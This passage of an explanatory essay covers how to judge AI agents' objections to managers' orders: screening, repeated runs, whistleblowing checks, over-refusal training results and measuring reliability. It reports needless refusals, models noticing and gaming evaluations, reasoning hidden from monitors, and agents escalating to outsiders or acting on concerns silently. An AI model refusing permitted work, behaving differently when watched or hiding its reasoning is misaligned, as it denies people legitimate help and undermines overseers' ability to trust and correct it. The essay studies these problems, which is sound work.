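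Merging objections that are worded alike can hide separate dangers, and it can also apply a manager's answer to facts she never saw. If she overrides an objection about one boiler and a second boiler then gives a higher reading, her earlier answer shouldn't close the new case. A merged entry should keep a list of the tasks in which the objections were raised, and it should reopen whenever an agent cites a document that the earlier objections didn't.

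A cap on the number of objections is cruder. If the company accepted the first 100 each month, its agents would reach the limit by the second day, and only about four of those objections would be valid. An agent that found a boiler problem on the 20th couldn't file a warning. The cap would work well if agents used their allowance for their best objections, but agents that could reliably identify those wouldn't need a cap.

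*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a better approach, designed for a related problem. A separate program checks an agent's proposed actions and sends some decisions to a human, at a rate set by the agent's mandate. If too many arrive, the agent loses part of its scope or a second person has to approve each decision. If objections were handled this way, an agent that exceeded its limit would stop handling leases until someone found out why, but every objection would still be logged. The paper acknowledges that this design can't control how carefully a person evaluates the decisions they receive.

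### Asking twice

When an agent objects to a task, the company could also run the task again in a fresh conversation and keep the entry only if the agent objects again. If the errors are independent, agents would object twice to 81 of the 100 tasks that warrant it (90% × 90%) and to about 40 of the 99,900 acceptable tasks (2% × 2%). The predictive value would rise from 4.3% to 67%, but this would require about 2,100 extra runs and lose nine valid objections.

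Unlike independent errors, errors that recur under the same conditions will show up again in the second run. In the table, the misses stay independent and only the false objections vary.

| | Valid entries | Spurious entries | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One answer** | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| **Two answers, all false objections random** | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| **Two answers, half of them recur every time** | 81 | 1,009 | 7.4% |
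| **Two answers, all of them recur every time** | 81 | 1,998 | 3.9% |

In the last row, asking twice makes the log slightly worse because it removes only valid entries. The third row is more discouraging, because asking twice helps little even though half the false objections are random. Most of the surviving entries will be valid only if no more than about 2% of the false objections recur.

Real agents are unlikely to come close to that. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested seldom changed their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so an identical second run would probably repeat most mistakes. The second run should therefore use a reworded order or another developer's model. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), British guidance on AI in public services already recommends checks for consistency: the audit offices' guide suggests running the same prompt several times, and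 the government's testing framework suggests looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts.

Requiring two objections also discards many objections in doubtful cases. An agent that objects to the boiler order in 60% of runs will object in both of two runs only 36% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers discards fewer of these objections. If errors are independent, it would keep 97 valid entries and 118 spurious ones, which is more valid entries and fewer spurious ones than a single answer would keep. But it means running every task at least twice, about 104,000 extra runs, because a problem missed in the first run is recorded only if the second and third runs both find it. A company that can't afford this can still use the second answer to rank entries instead of deleting them.

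### Screening by a second model or a person

A screener reads each objection and decides whether it should reach the manager. If a second model did the screening and forwarded 95% of the valid objections and 10% of the spurious ones, the manager would get about 86 valid objections and 200 spurious ones. Three in ten would be valid, and she could read them all in 48 hours.

The screener would also reject four or five valid objections along with about 1,800 spurious ones. Someone who checked 200 of the rejected objections at random would probably find no valid ones, and might conclude that the screener makes no mistakes. It is better to test the screener on objections already known to be valid. AISI did a similar test with a model it built to spot cheating in its own evaluations. After revising the model several times to reduce false positives, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people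 had found by hand, to see how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

A second model helps most if it has information the first lacked, such as the insurer's records. If it comes from the same developer and sees the same files, it may misread the lease clause in the same way and approve the objection.

A human screener has the opposite weakness, since she may follow whatever the agent's wording suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. A screener could first read the order and the engineer's notes, write down any problem she found, and only then open the objection. This would take too long for all 2,088 entries but would suit the few with the worst possible harm. The same guide suggests recording how often reviewers approve something without opening the evidence,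 and testing the route by sending a real rejection through it. Such a test might show that the named safety officer has left the company.

### A procedure from whistleblowing

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, set out more formal screening steps for an AI system that reports wrongdoing by its producer, the organization that built or deployed it. They want to avoid "random snitching", in which an agent emails a regulator or a newspaper because something looked suspicious. In their scheme, an institution watches for broken rules and provides authorized reporting channels. A report that reveals something secret counts as protected whistleblowing only if it comes through one of those channels and passes four checks:

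1. The agent had privileged access to the information, through its role or the system's permissions.
2. The report makes a non-trivial claim that the producer has done wrong, or is about to.
3. The claim is coherent, and no highly reliable evidence contradicts it.
4. The report starts with the producer's own compliance staff. An independent auditor or a regulator comes first only in urgent cases.

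If a report passes, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, opens an investigation and limits who can see the disclosed material. If the compliance staff fail to act, the case can go to the auditor. If a report fails, the institution treats it as an unauthorized disclosure and can impose a sanction.

An objection to the manager reveals no secrets, so the rules about secrecy don't apply, but the second and third checks are still useful. The boiler warning passes both. The complaint about the tenants' newsletter fails the second because it was accurate but trivial. The objection about the elevator fails the third because the certificate in the folder contradicts it. A report on the clean-water company in Anthropic's whistleblowing study would also fail the third, since the documents showed that the water was safe.

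The first check needs adapting for internal objections, where a reviewer would ask whether the agent had really opened the documents it cited. The order of escalation carries over too. The agent would go to its manager first, then perhaps to a safety officer if the manager doesn't answer in time or the danger is urgent.

An AI's objection shouldn't be filed under a pseudonym, as a human whistleblower's might be, because a reviewer who wants to rerun the case has to know exactly which model produced it. A pseudonym protects a human from an angry employer. An operator can also retaliate, in a sense, by changing the settings of an agent whose objections it dislikes, so a log of those changes would be the closest equivalent to that protection.

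Slavkovik and colleagues offer only a sketch, which they have not tested on any reports, and they leave hard terms such as "urgent" for others to define. The third check could also screen out serious, valid objections. If the company forged the elevator certificate, an agent that doubted it would be contradicting an official record, and a screener who trusted official records would throw the objection out. Objections that fail this check should go to a less urgent pile, where an auditor can still find them.

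### Training models to object less

The remedies so far don't change the agent's judgment. A developer can also train the next model to object less often, but experiments on refusals suggest that this may reduce valid objections too.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* why valid and spurious refusals are hard to separate. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Two of the models came to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of prompts that only looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", rose above 20%. Training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it processes similarly, and these models processed the two kinds of prompt very similarly. Reducing refusals of one kind of prompt therefore tends to reduce refusals of the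 other.

The same link appears when researchers adjust a finished model. They can make it refuse more by adding a pattern to its internal activity, and they can vary the pattern's strength. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), correct and needless refusals rose together across the whole range of strengths, and the gap between them was widest at medium strengths. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that some adjustments sharply reduced refusals but also let more attacks succeed.

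Methods that aim to reduce only the needless refusals do better, usually at some cost:

- In *OPIUM* (2026), ordinary steering toward refusal cut a Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut its full answers to harmless ones from 56% to 38%. The new method raised the full answers to 61% and gave back nearly three-quarters of the safety gain. The model still ended up better on both measures than it had started.
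- *EmoRSS* (2026) targets needless refusals of emotional messages. It left harmful compliance unchanged in one model and raised it from 0.52% to 2.08% in another.
- Lu and colleagues first trained their models to process the two kinds of prompt differently, and then taught them to refuse. They report fewer needless refusals with the safety benefits intact. One of their five tests of needless refusal seems to use the same 250 prompts as that first stage of training, so the other four are better evidence.

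Safety training usually shows a model a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by an explanation. In the experiment most relevant to objection records, Kim and Kim (2026, *Refuse without Refusal*) removed the stock phrase and trained models on the explanation alone. In one version, the explanation named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of "this kind of behavior". The ranges below cover two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful and two sets of harmful ones.

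| Model and training examples | Helped with harmless requests | Helped with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, stock refusal and reason** | 39–41% | 2% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, specific reason only** | 72–80% | 4–5% |
| **Mistral 7B, stock refusal and reason** | 49–55% | 0–1% |
| **Mistral 7B, specific reason only** | 83–85% | 6–8% |

Kim and Kim think the stock phrase teaches models to react to surface features, such as the words "blow up" in a question about balloons. The improvement is large, and on four harder sets of adversarial prompts the models trained only on reasons did about as well as the others. But Mistral's rate of helping with plainly harmful requests rose from almost zero to about 7%, which an operator might not accept.

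These are small models, and a comparison across models is more encouraging. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one test, Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and complied with 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%. The tradeoff within a single model therefore needn't hold between models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes Anthropic's April 2026 model as very good at refusing harmful requests with few extra needless refusals.

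All of this evidence concerns refusals. We can only guess how training would affect an agent that objects and then complies, and the log would be a poor guide. Suppose retraining removed 95% of the invented company's spurious objections and half of the valid ones. The log would shrink to 145 entries, 31% of them valid, and everyone would probably call the training a success. But the agents would now miss 55 real problems a month instead of 10. The managers responsible for the 45 newly missed problems would have clean records, as if they had stopped giving bad orders.

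The choice of training signal affects how likely this is. If the developer trains the model on users' ratings, the boiler manager's irritation counts against the one objection that mattered. Ratings from people who see the file but have no stake in the order would be safer. Simple rules are also risky. Anthropic worries in its constitution that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about avoiding blame than about the people it helps. A rule to log a concern whenever money is involved could have a similar effect. A rule never to question a manager could be worse, because the model might act on its concern without mentioning it.

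### Measuring how reliable the objections are

A company can't tell whether any of these remedies worked from the size of its log or from overall accuracy alone. *Beyond accuracy* cites an illustrative threshold in the British testing framework, under which reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The invented agents could object to 19% of acceptable tasks and still meet that threshold, even with fewer than one in 200 of their objections valid.

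Grading a random sample of entries measures predictive value directly, provided the graders don't know what the manager decided or what happened next. If they find nine valid objections in 200, the true share is probably between 2% and 8%. That range is narrow enough to show that reading the log is worthwhile, but it includes the 5% that would justify written replies in the earlier example. A company therefore needs a larger sample to decide whether to require written replies than to decide whether to read the log.

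The graders shouldn't ask the model whether its objection was sound. During the dispute over Claude's alleged sabotage, Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, said that chatbots nearly always apologize when challenged, even if they made the right choice (reported by the Vietnamese news site Soha in *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*).

The company can measure the detection rate with planted cases, but not by sampling the log. It gives the agent invented tasks in matched pairs, such as two otherwise identical files, one with a high carbon monoxide reading for a boiler and one with a normal reading. An agent that objects to both is probably reacting to the subject, and one that objects to neither hasn't read the notes.

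The agent may, however, recognize the plant as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. Considering the possibility needn't change what a model does, but a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts the same model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice.

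The post criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how the awareness changed behavior, and the direction of the effect isn't obvious. An agent that suspects a test of its ethics might object more than usual, which would make its detection rate look too high. It might object less if it suspects a test of needless caution. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина reports in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) that OpenAI found models with high scores for "metagaming" heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests.

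Building planted tasks from real past tasks should help, and AISI has developed a tool that simulates realistic workplaces for this reason. A company can also compare the objection rate in its tests with the rate in its log. The invented agents object to about 2.1% of their real tasks, so if they objected to only 0.3% of planted acceptable ones, the planted tasks would be a poor imitation of the work.

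Tasks on which the agent stayed silent need a separate check, because a model can fail to raise a problem that it would recognize if asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Random checks would rarely find any of the invented company's ten missed problems, but a second model that flags problems more readily can narrow the search. If it flagged eight of the ten and 2% of the other silent tasks, a reviewer who read 500 flagged tasks would expect to find two missed problems, whereas 500 random silent tasks would have about a 5% chance of containing even one. The resulting count is still a minimum, because it excludes problems that both models overlooked.

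Reviewers could also search the agent's written reasoning for concerns it didn't raise, but this may become less useful if models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in AISI's tests managed only six-minute problems this way.

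### Publishing each model's record

If companies published these measurements, reviewers would know how much weight an unfamiliar agent's objections usually deserve, and buyers could avoid agents that object to harmless things. Developers would then have a commercial reason to reduce misplaced concern as well as refusals.

A predictive value published on its own can mislead, because it depends on how common real problems are in the work as well as on the agent's judgment. Developers could also raise it by training their models to object only to blatant problems. Publishing the detection rate too would make that visible, although detection rates are harder to compare fairly. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, two AI models acting as judges largely agreed about needless refusals but differed much more about which answers were harmful.

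The operator may also be the wrong party to grade objections. An operator that expects lawsuits over its overrides benefits from labeling its agent's objections spurious, while the developer benefits from labeling them valid. An outside grader paid by neither would be more credible, but would need access to the leases, medical notes and anything else the agent had read. Reports should also give the exact model version and kind of work for each figure, since an update can leave earlier figures describing a version no longer in use.
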